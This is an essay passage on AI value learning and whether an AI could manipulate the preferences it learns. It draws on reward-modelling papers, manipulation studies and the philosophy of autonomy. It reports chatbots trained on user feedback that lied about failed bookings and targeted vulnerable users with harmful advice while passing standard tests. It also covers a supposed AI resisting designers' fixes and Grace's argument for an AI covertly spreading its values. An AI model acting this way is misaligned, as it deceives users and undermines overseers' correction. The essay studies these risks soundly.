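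AI accounts that join in conversations may do better. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted well over a thousand AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. They decided not to publish the study after an outcry over the lack of consent, but their draft reported that the AI comments succeeded several times as often as human ones. However, people who visit that forum are asking to hear the other side.

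An AI that learns values from public posts may count fake accounts as real residents, and those accounts may also persuade real people by making a view look popular. A fake crowd could in theory supply the repeated contacts that mattered in Centola's experiments, but no one has shown that this changes deeply held values.

### Slanted text

Outsiders can also try to influence the text that AI models learn from. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda about a third of the time. Other researchers suspected that the network existed mainly to influence chatbots, because few people read it. But when Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year, only 5% of the answers repeated the false claims and 8% mentioned the network's sites, mostly in response to questions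 that better sources hadn't covered. They concluded that the chatbots lacked good information on those questions and that the network had not successfully manipulated the chatbots.

Governments that publish on a much larger scale may have more influence. Hannah Waight and colleagues (2025) found large amounts of Chinese state propaganda in public collections of training text. When they trained an open model on more of it, the model gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

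A government doesn't need to have planned this, since it presumably wrote most of the material for human readers. But a writing assistant trained on this text might pass the slant on to its users, and if they resembled the people in Jakesch's experiment, most would think its suggestions were balanced.

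## Could the value learner change the people it learns from?

An AI whose job is to satisfy people's values could gain a great deal when those people change their minds, unlike a slanted writing assistant, which gains nothing. Suppose the town's AI is instructed only to satisfy the residents' values, whatever they are.

The instruction tells the AI where to find the values but doesn't list them, so the AI studies the residents. It learns that their values depend partly on their genes and partly on their upbringing, their friends, what they read and, now, the AI's own actions. If it keeps the common, the town's children will play there and many will grow up loving it, but if it builds houses, they will grow up in the houses instead. The AI can't avoid influencing what people want, so it has some choice about which values it will later have to satisfy, and the instruction doesn't say how to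 make that choice.

How much choice a value learner has over people's values depends on how persuasive it is and how much harm it is willing to do. It would at least have the methods of schools and churches, which can change what people value a good deal in a generation.

In the earlier example with scaled utilities, the AI's best option was a compromise that scored 68 out of a possible 100. It could score 100 by first teaching everyone to love the common and then keeping it, or by teaching everyone to love the houses and then building them. So the AI has a reason to make the residents agree, whichever option they agree on. An AI that added up utilities without rescaling them would score even higher by making people intensely love something cheap, such as gravel.

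The AI can influence the residents' values without changing its own goal, which is to satisfy whatever values they hold. The reason agents usually have to protect their goals, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill, therefore doesn't stop it. Similarly, a waiter who must bring customers whatever they order is still doing his job if he talks them into the soup that is already hot. The AI might even resist designers who tried to close this loophole, since a new instruction would change its goal. Designers could avoid this by telling the AI from the start to satisfy the values people held on a particular date, or by building a learner that can't gain from influencing what it learns, but each defence has problems.

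An AI could change a person's preferences without persuading her, by limiting what she can do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a robot and a person making soup together in a video game. The person enjoys whichever task she has been doing lately, and the robot tries to maximise her enjoyment as well as the score. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes carrying onions has more to enjoy. The robot therefore stands in front of the plates until she gives up and fetches onions. Real people's preferences seem to shift a little like this. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were initially weak.

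### A model of people who change

The standard model of an AI's decisions is a Markov decision process. The world is in some state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state. A reward function, which stays the same throughout, scores what happened. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes her preferences but also her beliefs and moods. An action can now change the person as well as the world, with probabilities that depend on both:

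$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so different versions of the same person can score the same event differently. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every version of the person the AI could bring about. The AI then has no definite objective to maximise until someone decides which versions' reward functions count.

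In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and at each step his AI can show him some or leave him alone. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and being left alone turns him back into his old self. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to seeing conspiracy theories. Converted Bob gives 100 points to seeing them and −100 to being left alone.

Suppose Bob scores each step according to the values he holds when it begins. His totals depend on how many steps the AI plans for:

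| Steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Converting Bob loses the AI 110 points on the first step and gains it 90 on every later one, so converting him is worthwhile once the AI plans at least three steps ahead.

The AI could instead use Bob's initial values to judge every step. It would then leave ordinary Bob alone, however far ahead it planned. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his values, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovered, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again periodically might not help, because the AI would be asking the converted Bob. An AI that consulted the town's residents every year would have the same problem.

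Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing to convert Bob because 800 is more than 100 assumes we can add up a person's satisfaction over time and compare the points of one version with those of another. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The two Bobs could also compete by stating more intense preferences, as the two sides did over the common. If ordinary Bob knew that the AI was planning ten steps, he could rate his first conspiracy theory at −1,000, which would make conversion worth −100 in total. Converted Bob could then rate each later one at 200, which would bring the total back to 800.

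Most people would say that the AI should leave Bob alone. But Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with the same numbers. Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants the AI to nudge her in future, even when she is too tired to want it. Many people would approve of at least some nudging here, although others would find it paternalistic. Any rule based only on the scores and on how people change must treat Bob and Diana alike.

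### How far ahead the AI looks

In Bob's case, an AI that plans only one or two steps ahead has no reason to convert him. More generally, if a permanent change in someone's values loses *C* points at first and then gains *g* extra points per step, it raises the total score once the AI plans for more than about *C*/*g* further steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases where the person can change only once. An AI that maximises her satisfaction at each moment will change her if it looks far enough ahead and her average score afterwards can be higher, by any fixed margin, than the AI could achieve without changing her.

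That seems to favour short-sighted AI. Planning further ahead also allows more kinds of influence, because some take many steps. But a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes people trust a site less later. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it, which was one reason YouTube tried longer planning horizons.

Short-sighted systems are also less useful. A tutor who plans only a minute ahead can't teach a difficult subject, and an AI that manages a riverside has to account for floods that may be decades away.

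### Eight answers to whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each of which counts the preferences of different versions of a person. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, helps to show how these notions differ. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He won't become one by himself. His AI could motivate him to, but once he is a poet, he hates it.

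| Notion | Whose values count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as she is then | The AI gains by making her easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back on everything | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI can lock in her first values, or push her into a life she will hate, as with Derek |
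| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI gives up on helping her do better than that, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how her values develop | In most of the examples, the AI can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | The AI chooses clickbait and can't plan |
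| Privileged reward | One version that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and satisfying it can still turn her into someone else |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Doing nothing is often the only policy that none of them objects to |

Recommenders trained to collect clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a privileged reward, because it is based on what an idealised version of people would want.

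Carroll and colleagues try to allow good influence with a rule called ParetoUD. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability": every version of the person must rate the AI's policy at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. In the clickbait example, this lets the AI serve ordinary news. But it can do nothing for Diana, because the tired version of her objects. The rule also becomes stricter as AI becomes more persuasive. For example, if an AI could make a resident hate houses, that hypothetical version of the resident could veto building any.

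Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be very useful, so designers will have to choose between an AI that rarely acts and one that relies on someone's judgment about which influence is acceptable. The examples show only that each notion can fail, and a ninth might do better. But the comparison between Bob and Diana applies to any rule of this kind. Better measurement wouldn't solve the problem, since the model already assumes the AI knows exactly what every version of a person wants. Designers could add information, such as whether the AI had lied to Bob, but they would have to decide which information matters.

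It can also be hard to say what counts as doing nothing. If the town has relied on its AI for ten years, switching it off would change people's lives too. Still, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage, without any theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

### What training has produced so far

An AI doesn't need to understand any of this to start changing people, because training reinforces whatever raises its score, and changing people may do that. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this possibility in news recommenders that predict what users will click. Such a system can improve its score by making better predictions, making its users more predictable, or driving away the unpredictable ones. They call the incentive to change the user base "hidden" if the training method doesn't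 lead the system to act on it.

Krueger and colleagues tested this in a small artificial problem. At each step, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so guessing zero for each gives the lowest expected error on that step. But whenever the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the program's average squared error now but can reduce its error later. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn to make such guesses. The researchers then trained several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many programs trained this way learned to guess above 0.5, although they were scored the same way as before.

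In a simulation of a news recommender, the same method made users' interests change earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations changed users, so the result isn't evidence of how easily real readers change. They also tried moving each program between different groups of users, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. That worked in the artificial problems but not in the news simulation.

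In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues did something similar with a chatbot. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by AI models. The chatbot had already had safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreeing with extreme political views.

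Much of this was flattery, which exploits what people already want, but some behaviour came closer to changing what they wanted. When a travel-booking chatbot hit an error, it often claimed that the booking had gone through, but sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather. A user who no longer wants to travel won't complain about not having a ticket. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they did it. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. Williams and colleagues admit that this last setting was unrealistic.

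When only 2% of users in the therapy setting would reward harmful advice, the chatbot learned to target them, using background notes that suggested they were gullible or dependent, and treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing wrong with the trained models. Mixing in more safety training didn't help much. Using another AI to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led the chatbot to manipulate people in subtler ways.

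Later work has mostly extended these worries. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) suggests that models trained to win over audiences may shape the preferences those audiences use to judge them. Its audiences were simulated too, and it notes that real people might punish made-up claims because they have outside knowledge. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) points out that chatbots mostly learn from all their users together, whereas recommenders adapt to each user separately. A chatbot that shifts some users' opinions and then learns from them could therefore pass the shift on to all its other users, although such influence isn't necessarily harmful or irreversible.

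The best evidence about real users and newer models comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used software to classify 1.5 million conversations without reading them, looking for ones that might give people false beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. False beliefs were the most common of these problems, but severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

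In the conversations that threatened people's value judgments, users typically asked Claude who was right in a quarrel. Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users what to do, and the users rarely disagreed. Sharma and colleagues found no case where this had clearly distorted someone's values, but they could have detected such a case only if the person mentioned it in the same conversation.

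They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average, as did those in which people had visibly come to believe something false. But people who said they regretted following Claude's advice gave lower ratings. A value learner that relied on approval would therefore get little warning from people who hadn't noticed that anything was wrong.

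But a developer's reward model may not score answers the way its users would. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over someone's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a standard reward model to pick the best answers. Choosing from more answers barely changed the rate of harmful ones, which suggests that the reward model neither favoured nor penalised them. This is more reassuring than the experiment by Williams and colleagues, who trained directly on users' approval, but a reward model that doesn't penalise harmful answers won't remove them either.

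The share of rated conversations with these risks grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't say whether newer models, different users or greater trust in Claude caused the increase. They also couldn't follow individuals across conversations, so they couldn't tell whether people's deeper values were changing.

### An AI with values of its own

So far the AI has had no preference among the values it might give people, but its owner might have one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", where a system gradually shifts what users want towards things that are commercially or politically useful, then appears to be serving those wants. According to the paper, this is likely to work especially well when the AI knows each user's weaknesses. In the large British study of political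 persuasion, personal details barely helped the AIs persuade people, but those conversations were short.

The AI might also have unusual values that nobody intended. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace (2024) argues that an AI too weak to take over the world would often do better to promote its values now than to hide them until it is strong enough, as people who worry about this often imagine. Her example is an AI that wants red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag with that pattern, invent an emoji or start some slang. If it talked to billions of people every day, it could also mention its values directly, take them for granted, or imply that elites share them.

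Grace argues that an AI with a 1 in 200 chance of taking over would do better to settle for 1% of the influence over the world, which might be worth about 1% of the future. This assumes that half as much influence is half as good, which may not hold for an AI that needs full control to get anything it wants. If Grace is right, we might see less secret plotting and more attempts to change human values, and those attempts could begin well before any AI could take over.

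A value-learning AI would make manipulating people's preferences more effective. Another AI that loved red stripes would only have to make the town's residents love them too, and the town's value-learning AI would then paint the stripes.

Grace isn't sure this would be bad. If people enjoy using the new symbols and the AI enjoys seeing them, everybody gains. She also limits the argument to fairly superficial values. A reader replied that stripes are harmless, but that an AI might want people to spend all their time making them. The reader thought the danger might depend on how "grabby" a value is, and whether it leaves room for others in a liberal society.

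Others would say that open persuasion is part of moral life. Kanwal and Tran note that Aristotle thought moral education should shape what people desire, and that democracies still teach children to be tolerant and fair. Public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Kanwal and Tran therefore think that designers should govern how AI changes people's preferences instead of treating those preferences as fixed, and that the changes should be ones people endorse on reflection. This is compatible with the aim of Krueger and colleagues, who want to remove an AI's incentive to change people without giving it an incentive to keep them the same. People should still be able to change their minds because of a good argument.

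This seems right but incomplete. An AI that argued openly for keeping the common would be doing what any resident may do, but implying that elites share a value, as in Grace's example, isn't open argument. A teacher also influences only a few hundred children and can't redesign the town once they agree with her, whereas the AI could talk to everyone and then act on what it had taught them.

Politicians also persuade people and then act on the result, but they have rivals trying to persuade the same voters, and they can lose. The town could set up rivals to its AI, but they would probably have to be AIs too, since even expert human persuaders already do worse than AIs.

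## How can genuine value change be told from manipulation?

People get most of their values from others, so an AI can't treat every outside influence as manipulation. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. She compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens closely for several weeks until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it.

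Most people would say that Daniel's love of jazz is his own and that something went wrong in Elsa's case, but it is harder to say what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction can stop people from governing themselves, but they disagree about why. Designers could borrow at least six tests from this debate and from everyday thinking.

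### Is it a good thing to value?

The simplest test is to examine the new value itself. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes theories on which autonomous people must be able to revise their values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones. On such a theory, someone whose values are plainly immoral or bad for her may lack autonomy. If a woman now wants only to obey her guru, we suspect that somebody has manipulated her, even if we don't yet know how.

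But there is nothing wrong with loving jazz, so this test can't distinguish Elsa from Daniel. People can also reach a terrible value through careful, independent thought. And whoever applies the test must already know which values are good. In a thought experiment on Arbital, the ancient Greeks tell a superintelligence to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. By that standard, a Greek who came to prefer peace would seem to have been manipulated.

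### Would she have agreed beforehand?

A change might instead be genuine if the person would have agreed to it in advance, knowing its effects. Gandhi's pill and Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories fail this test, while Daniel's appreciation of jazz passes because he set out to develop it.

Requiring a person's prior approval for a change in values also blocks moral growth. Suppose a man who dislikes foreigners moves to a street where many of his neighbours are foreign, and loses his prejudice after a few years. He would have refused this change beforehand because he thought his prejudice was right.

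Joe Carlsmith describes where complete loyalty to one's present values could lead. Some people who worry about AI think that a future optimised for even slightly wrong values would be worthless. Someone who applied this idea to every mind but her own would have to fear her future self too, since a book or a love affair might change what she cares about, so she would want her present self to take control of everything now. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion and presents it as a warning about the assumptions behind it.

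Consent can also be too permissive a test. In a story by the blogger Scott Alexander, somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more willing to murder. He could do a lot of good with the money, so he might accept. But he would then mind murder slightly less and have slightly less reason to refuse the next pill. He may agree to each pill in turn, although he would never have agreed at the start to become the person he ends up being.

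### Is she glad afterwards?

*Choosing for Changing Selves I* discusses whose values should decide when someone is considering parenthood and expects it to change her. She has to choose using her current values, though she will live with her later ones. Her later self also has the advantage of knowing what being a parent is like. The man who lost his prejudice would pass a test of later approval, as would most people who are grateful for their education.

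One test is whether the person approves of the change afterwards. A man who has lost a prejudice would pass, but so would Winston Smith, who loves Big Brother at the end of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, after the state has tortured him. Thorough manipulation leaves the victim satisfied, so the most effective manipulation is the most likely to pass this test. Requiring approval both before and after the change would exclude Winston's case, but it would also exclude that of the man who lost his prejudice.

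### Does she want to want it?

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed looking at what people want their desires to be. An addict may crave a drug and also wish that the craving didn't move him. Frankfurt thought the addict's will isn't free when he acts on the craving, because it isn't the will he wants. This explains why even a very strong craving may not represent the person who has it. Yudkowsky relies on a similar idea when he says that Fred's hatred of Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

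The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy notes that a strict version of this view also counts a willing addict as autonomous, meaning someone who can't resist the drug but doesn't object to being addicted. On this version, it makes no difference where his attitudes came from.

The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrated the problem in 1995 with a thought experiment about two colleagues. Ann is a very hard-working philosopher who chose that life after much reflection. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly give Beth Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and approves of her devotion completely when she thinks about it, so she passes Frankfurt's test if Ann does.

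Frankfurt accepted this result. He later wrote that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person could be responsible for acting on it, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway. That may be right about responsibility, but an AI that followed the same principle would disregard values implanted by a clumsy manipulator, whose victims have second thoughts, and accept values implanted by a skilled one.

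### Would she disown how it happened?

Historical theories try to distinguish Ann from Beth by how each came to be as she is. In 1991 John Christman proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her self-reflection at the time must also have been uninhibited and at least minimally rational. *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), by Mele, sets out these conditions. Mele later developed his own historical theory, based on whether the change bypassed a person's capacities for controlling her mental life. Beth's brainwashers bypassed hers, and she would surely have resisted them if she had been awake.

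Some people, however, resist changes that seem genuine. C. S. Lewis tried for years not to believe in God, and called himself "the most dejected and reluctant convert in all England" when he came to believe. He resisted partly because he found the arguments hard to answer. Under Christman's original conditions, Lewis's faith would not be his own, and neither would the unbelief of a priest who lost his faith despite fighting his doubts.

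Christman later changed the test to ask whether a person would feel alienated from the value when she considered how she came to hold it. Lewis would pass, but only because the test now relies on the judgment of the later self, whom a manipulator may have changed. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* also discusses the worry that such tests assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The tests also offer little guidance on small children, who have few capacities for self-control that anyone could bypass.

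### Did it come through reasons?

Perhaps a value change is genuine if it came about through reasons, without deception or pressure. Applying this test requires an account of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups most accounts into three kinds.

Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses reason, but this covers too little or too much, depending on what "bypasses reason" means. If it means something like hypnosis, very little counts as manipulation. If it means influence that people don't notice, guilt trips and nagging don't count, because their victims do notice them. If it means any influence that isn't rational, even dressing up for a job interview counts.

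Other accounts treat manipulation as trickery. Iago, for example, tricks Othello into unwarranted jealousy as well as false beliefs. *Interpersonal Manipulation* considers this the most influential approach and says it covers many standard cases, but argues that it fails in the most important ones. It is also hard to apply to a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, since he isn't tricking anybody. Accounts based on pressure do cover the teenager, but most of their supporters say only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Noggle suggests that all manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. Trickery gives them faulty beliefs or feelings, and pressure gets them to act against their better judgment.

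Even if we could define manipulation perfectly, its absence might be the wrong test of genuine value change. Noggle imagines a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. Her resolve survives because of the manipulation, yet it seems more her own than the temptation does. Conversely, Daniel came to love jazz by listening to a lot of it, without anyone arguing him into it.

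A value learner faces a further problem if manipulation depends on the manipulator's attitude. According to Michael Klenk, whose view Noggle also discusses, manipulators don't care whether their methods reveal reasons to the people they influence. Suppose the faction in the riverside town prints a leaflet of true facts about floods, chosen only to frighten people, and an honest neighbour hands out the same leaflet because she thinks people should know. Under this account, the faction may be manipulating people while the neighbour is not, which is a sensible distinction if we are deciding whom to blame. But residents who read the leaflet learn the same facts and may end up with the same values, whoever gave it to them, so it would be strange for the AI to count one group's values and ignore the other's. And when a contagious value spreads without anyone planning it, there may be no manipulator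 to blame, even if people have stopped thinking for themselves.

### Being able to turn back

Ammann's own account is based on how far people direct a change in their values, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up jazz at any time. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meetings, but the cult then used methods that made it hard for her to reconsider. Ammann adds a third jazz lover, Finley, who had no particular interest in jazz until a recommendation system kept suggesting videos about it. Finley could have stopped watching, but the system may have exploited a tendency to watch compulsively. Ammann considers this case ambiguous.

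Real cults often have less power over people than the one in her example. When the sociologist Eileen Barker studied people who attended Unification Church workshops in London in 1979, she found that about nine in ten didn't join, and that most of those who did left within a couple of years. So an AI shouldn't assume that everyone in a strange group is controlled by it.

The ability to turn back is a useful sign of genuine value change, but people sometimes have good reason to give it up. One of Ammann's readers compared some changes to crossing a rope bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann also accepts that her approach would rule out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that turned everyone against war, unless the button somehow gave everybody a proper say. She thinks dropping that requirement would risk something much worse.

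### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses people whose wants shrink to fit what they can get. In the fable behind the title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour, though nobody has tricked or pressured him. Elster asks why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if hardship may already have reduced those wants.

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey in India asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half the widowers said it was poor or indifferent, compared with fewer than 3% of the widows, though there was little reason to think the widows were healthier. The economist Amartya Sen concluded from this that deprived people can get so used to their condition that they stop complaining. The survey measured how people saw their health rather than what they wanted, but an AI that relied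 on complaints would have helped the widowers first.

Elster distinguished these "adaptive preferences" from deliberate attempts to be content with less, and from preferences that people form by trying things. Someone who prefers the village after living in both a city and a village isn't like the fox, who never tasted the grapes. One test is to make the missing option available. If the fox wants the grapes again once he can reach them, his indifference was probably an adaptation. The town's AI could likewise offer a garden to a tenant who has always said that she doesn't care about gardens. If she takes it, that suggests her indifference was an adaptation too. If she refuses, she may really dislike gardening, or she may have been without a garden for so long that the offer comes too late to change her preference.

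### Five cases

The following cases show where the tests disagree.

- A resident wants houses on the common until she learns that it floods every spring. She now opposes them.
- A man tries heroin out of curiosity and becomes addicted. He hates his craving.
- A sect isolates a recruit from her family, deprives her of sleep and teaches her that doubt is evil. Ten years later she is content.
- A man's family has grazed cattle on the common for generations and brought him up to love it. He is free to question this but rarely does.
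- Three hundred residents openly agree to edit their values, using some safe future technique, so that they detest any compromise over the common and the AI gives them more of it.

| Test | Learns a fact | Addict | Cult recruit | Raised in a tradition | Group that edits its values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new value is good | Passes | Fails | Depends on what the sect teaches | Passes if the tradition is good | Probably passes |
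| The earlier self would agree | Passes | Fails | Fails | No earlier self to ask | Passes |
| The later self approves | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| She wants to have the value | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| She would not disown its history | Passes | Fails | Fails, since the sect inhibits reflection | Usually passes | Passes |
| It came through reasons, without tricks or pressure | Passes | Fails | Fails | Partly | Mostly passes |

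The tests all agree on each of the two easiest cases, although the addict would do better on some tests if he were happy with his addiction. The recruit passes tests based only on her present attitudes but fails those that take into account how she acquired them. The man who grew up with a tradition is a problem for any strict test. His parents gave him some reasons, but he mostly absorbed his love of the common before he could assess it. People acquire much of what they value this way, so a test that excluded him would leave an AI with very little to learn.

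The group does surprisingly well, since its members understood the change, chose it and still approve of it. The only doubt is about their reasons. Detesting the compromise would help them get their way, which gave them a reason to make themselves detest it but no reason to think it is bad. That seems a fairly small defect, because a man who takes up religion to save his marriage may end up with a sincere faith.

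### The complaint against the group

If the group's new values are authentic, its neighbours need an objection other than manipulation. Louis's taste for plovers' eggs was also authentic, and nobody had manipulated him into it. But it seemed unfair that other people had to pay for a taste he had chosen to develop.

The three hundred residents are in the same position. If anyone is wronged, it is their neighbours, who lose influence through no fault of their own. Tests of autonomy concern the relation between a person and her own values, so they can't be expected to detect a wrong done to other people.

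Changing the tests to disqualify any value that a person adopted in order to gain influence would also rule out some changes that most of us would approve of. Suppose women who have learned to be content with very little, as Sen's widows may have been, meet, talk about their lives and encourage each other to demand more, partly because they know that people who ask for little get little. They deliberately become harder to satisfy, and they gain influence from it. Most of us would approve because they had less than their fair share, whereas the residents who edited their values were already getting a fair share. A test that treats these groups differently has to rely on some idea of what people are owed.

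Designers can therefore accept the group's values as real and still deny the group extra influence for having adopted them. They don't have to decide that the values are fake, which would be insulting and probably false.

### What could an AI actually apply?

Several of the tests become less reliable once an AI has to apply them. If an AI may change people whenever they approve afterwards, it has a reason to produce the approval too, as in Bob's case. Likewise, if the test is whether people want their new desires, the AI has a reason to make them want those desires. An AI that must get the earlier self's agreement can't manufacture approval afterwards, but it would never help the prejudiced man improve. If the AI already had a trusted standard for judging the content of people's values, its designers wouldn't need it to learn values from people.

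Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) replaces these tests with a prediction of what people would want if they were changed in certain ways. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky's three main changes are knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and having more self-knowledge, along with some more self-control. For example, a man believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would discover a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them, and he might change his mind.

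More facts and self-knowledge would expose many tricks, but the clause about arguments again requires a way to tell genuine persuasion from manipulation. Arbital excludes arguments that merely hack the brain by using the conditions that the person herself would endorse for telling them from valid ones. But a cult recruit might endorse the condition that unbelievers cannot make valid arguments. Self-control has a similar difficulty, because, as Arbital acknowledges, it raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

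A cruder approach would look for damage and ignore whether people endorse the change. With present methods, large changes in people's values often require terrifying them, burdening them with crippling guilt, lying to them or forbidding them to think about certain subjects. This does visible damage, so an AI could refuse to use any method that causes it, and perhaps discount values that other people had produced this way. This approach doesn't require a theory of autonomy, and it would identify both the sect and the threat of eternal torture as manipulation.

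However, gentle methods can also change people a great deal. Ordinary upbringing produces very different values in different places without injuring anyone, and no particular upbringing reveals what people are "really" like. Future techniques might change people's deepest values with no side effects at all. The brainwashers left Beth healthy and productive, and the three hundred residents are also healthy. Harm is also weak evidence of manipulation, since people who lose their faith through honest reflection often suffer badly.

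Kanwal and Tran turn several of these ideas into limits on what an AI may do. It must not make people's short-term wants conflict too much with their deeper values or leave them wishing that things had gone differently. It must not add to the factual errors behind their preferences, and when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. It must also limit its influence. Let $\Delta_\theta(t)$ be the distance at time *t* between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and what they would be under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. Then

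$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here *B* limits the AI's total influence and $\delta_{\max}$ limits how far it may move the person at any one time.

An AI could calculate such limits if it could measure preferences well, but the limits don't quite match what we care about. Suppose the AI measures a resident's love of the common once a year on a ten-point scale, with *B* set at 15 and $\delta_{\max}$ at 5. A good argument moves her by 2 points for ten years, which adds up to 20, so the AI may not use it. A scare that moves her by 5 points for one year, just before a decision, adds up to only 5, so the limits allow it. The rule against factual errors would exclude the scare if it relied on a false claim. But a lasting change always counts as more influence than a brief one of the same size, and good reasons ought to have lasting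 effects.

The other limits also have gaps. The contented recruit has few internal conflicts and no regrets, so the sect does well on those measures, although it has reduced her options. Kanwal and Tran admit that their list isn't uniquely correct and depends on moral choices. They also say that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, as adaptive preferences may.

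An AI can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't make every kind of influence acceptable. Noggle gives a good example of why in a discussion of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice. A man on a crowded train can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival out of the door so that the rival misses a job interview.

### Is there a neutral test?

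One of Ammann's readers thought the whole problem rested on a confusion. On this view, a person's real values are the ones she doesn't want to change, and an apparent change in values is only a change in the means to them. But Beth doesn't want to lose her new devotion to philosophy either, so we would still have to choose between her old values and her new ones.

A more serious worry is that any choice between these tests depends on our own values. Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's point that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, but values don't get corrected in the same way. Yudkowsky was explaining why an AI that reflects on its goals might end up wanting almost anything, and Carlsmith asks why this shouldn't also apply to humans. If it does, there may be no neutral way to check a test for manipulation. Someone who prizes independence will probably like Christman's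 questions about history, whereas a traditional community may regard constant self-examination as disloyal, and each can accuse the other of choosing the test that protects its own values.

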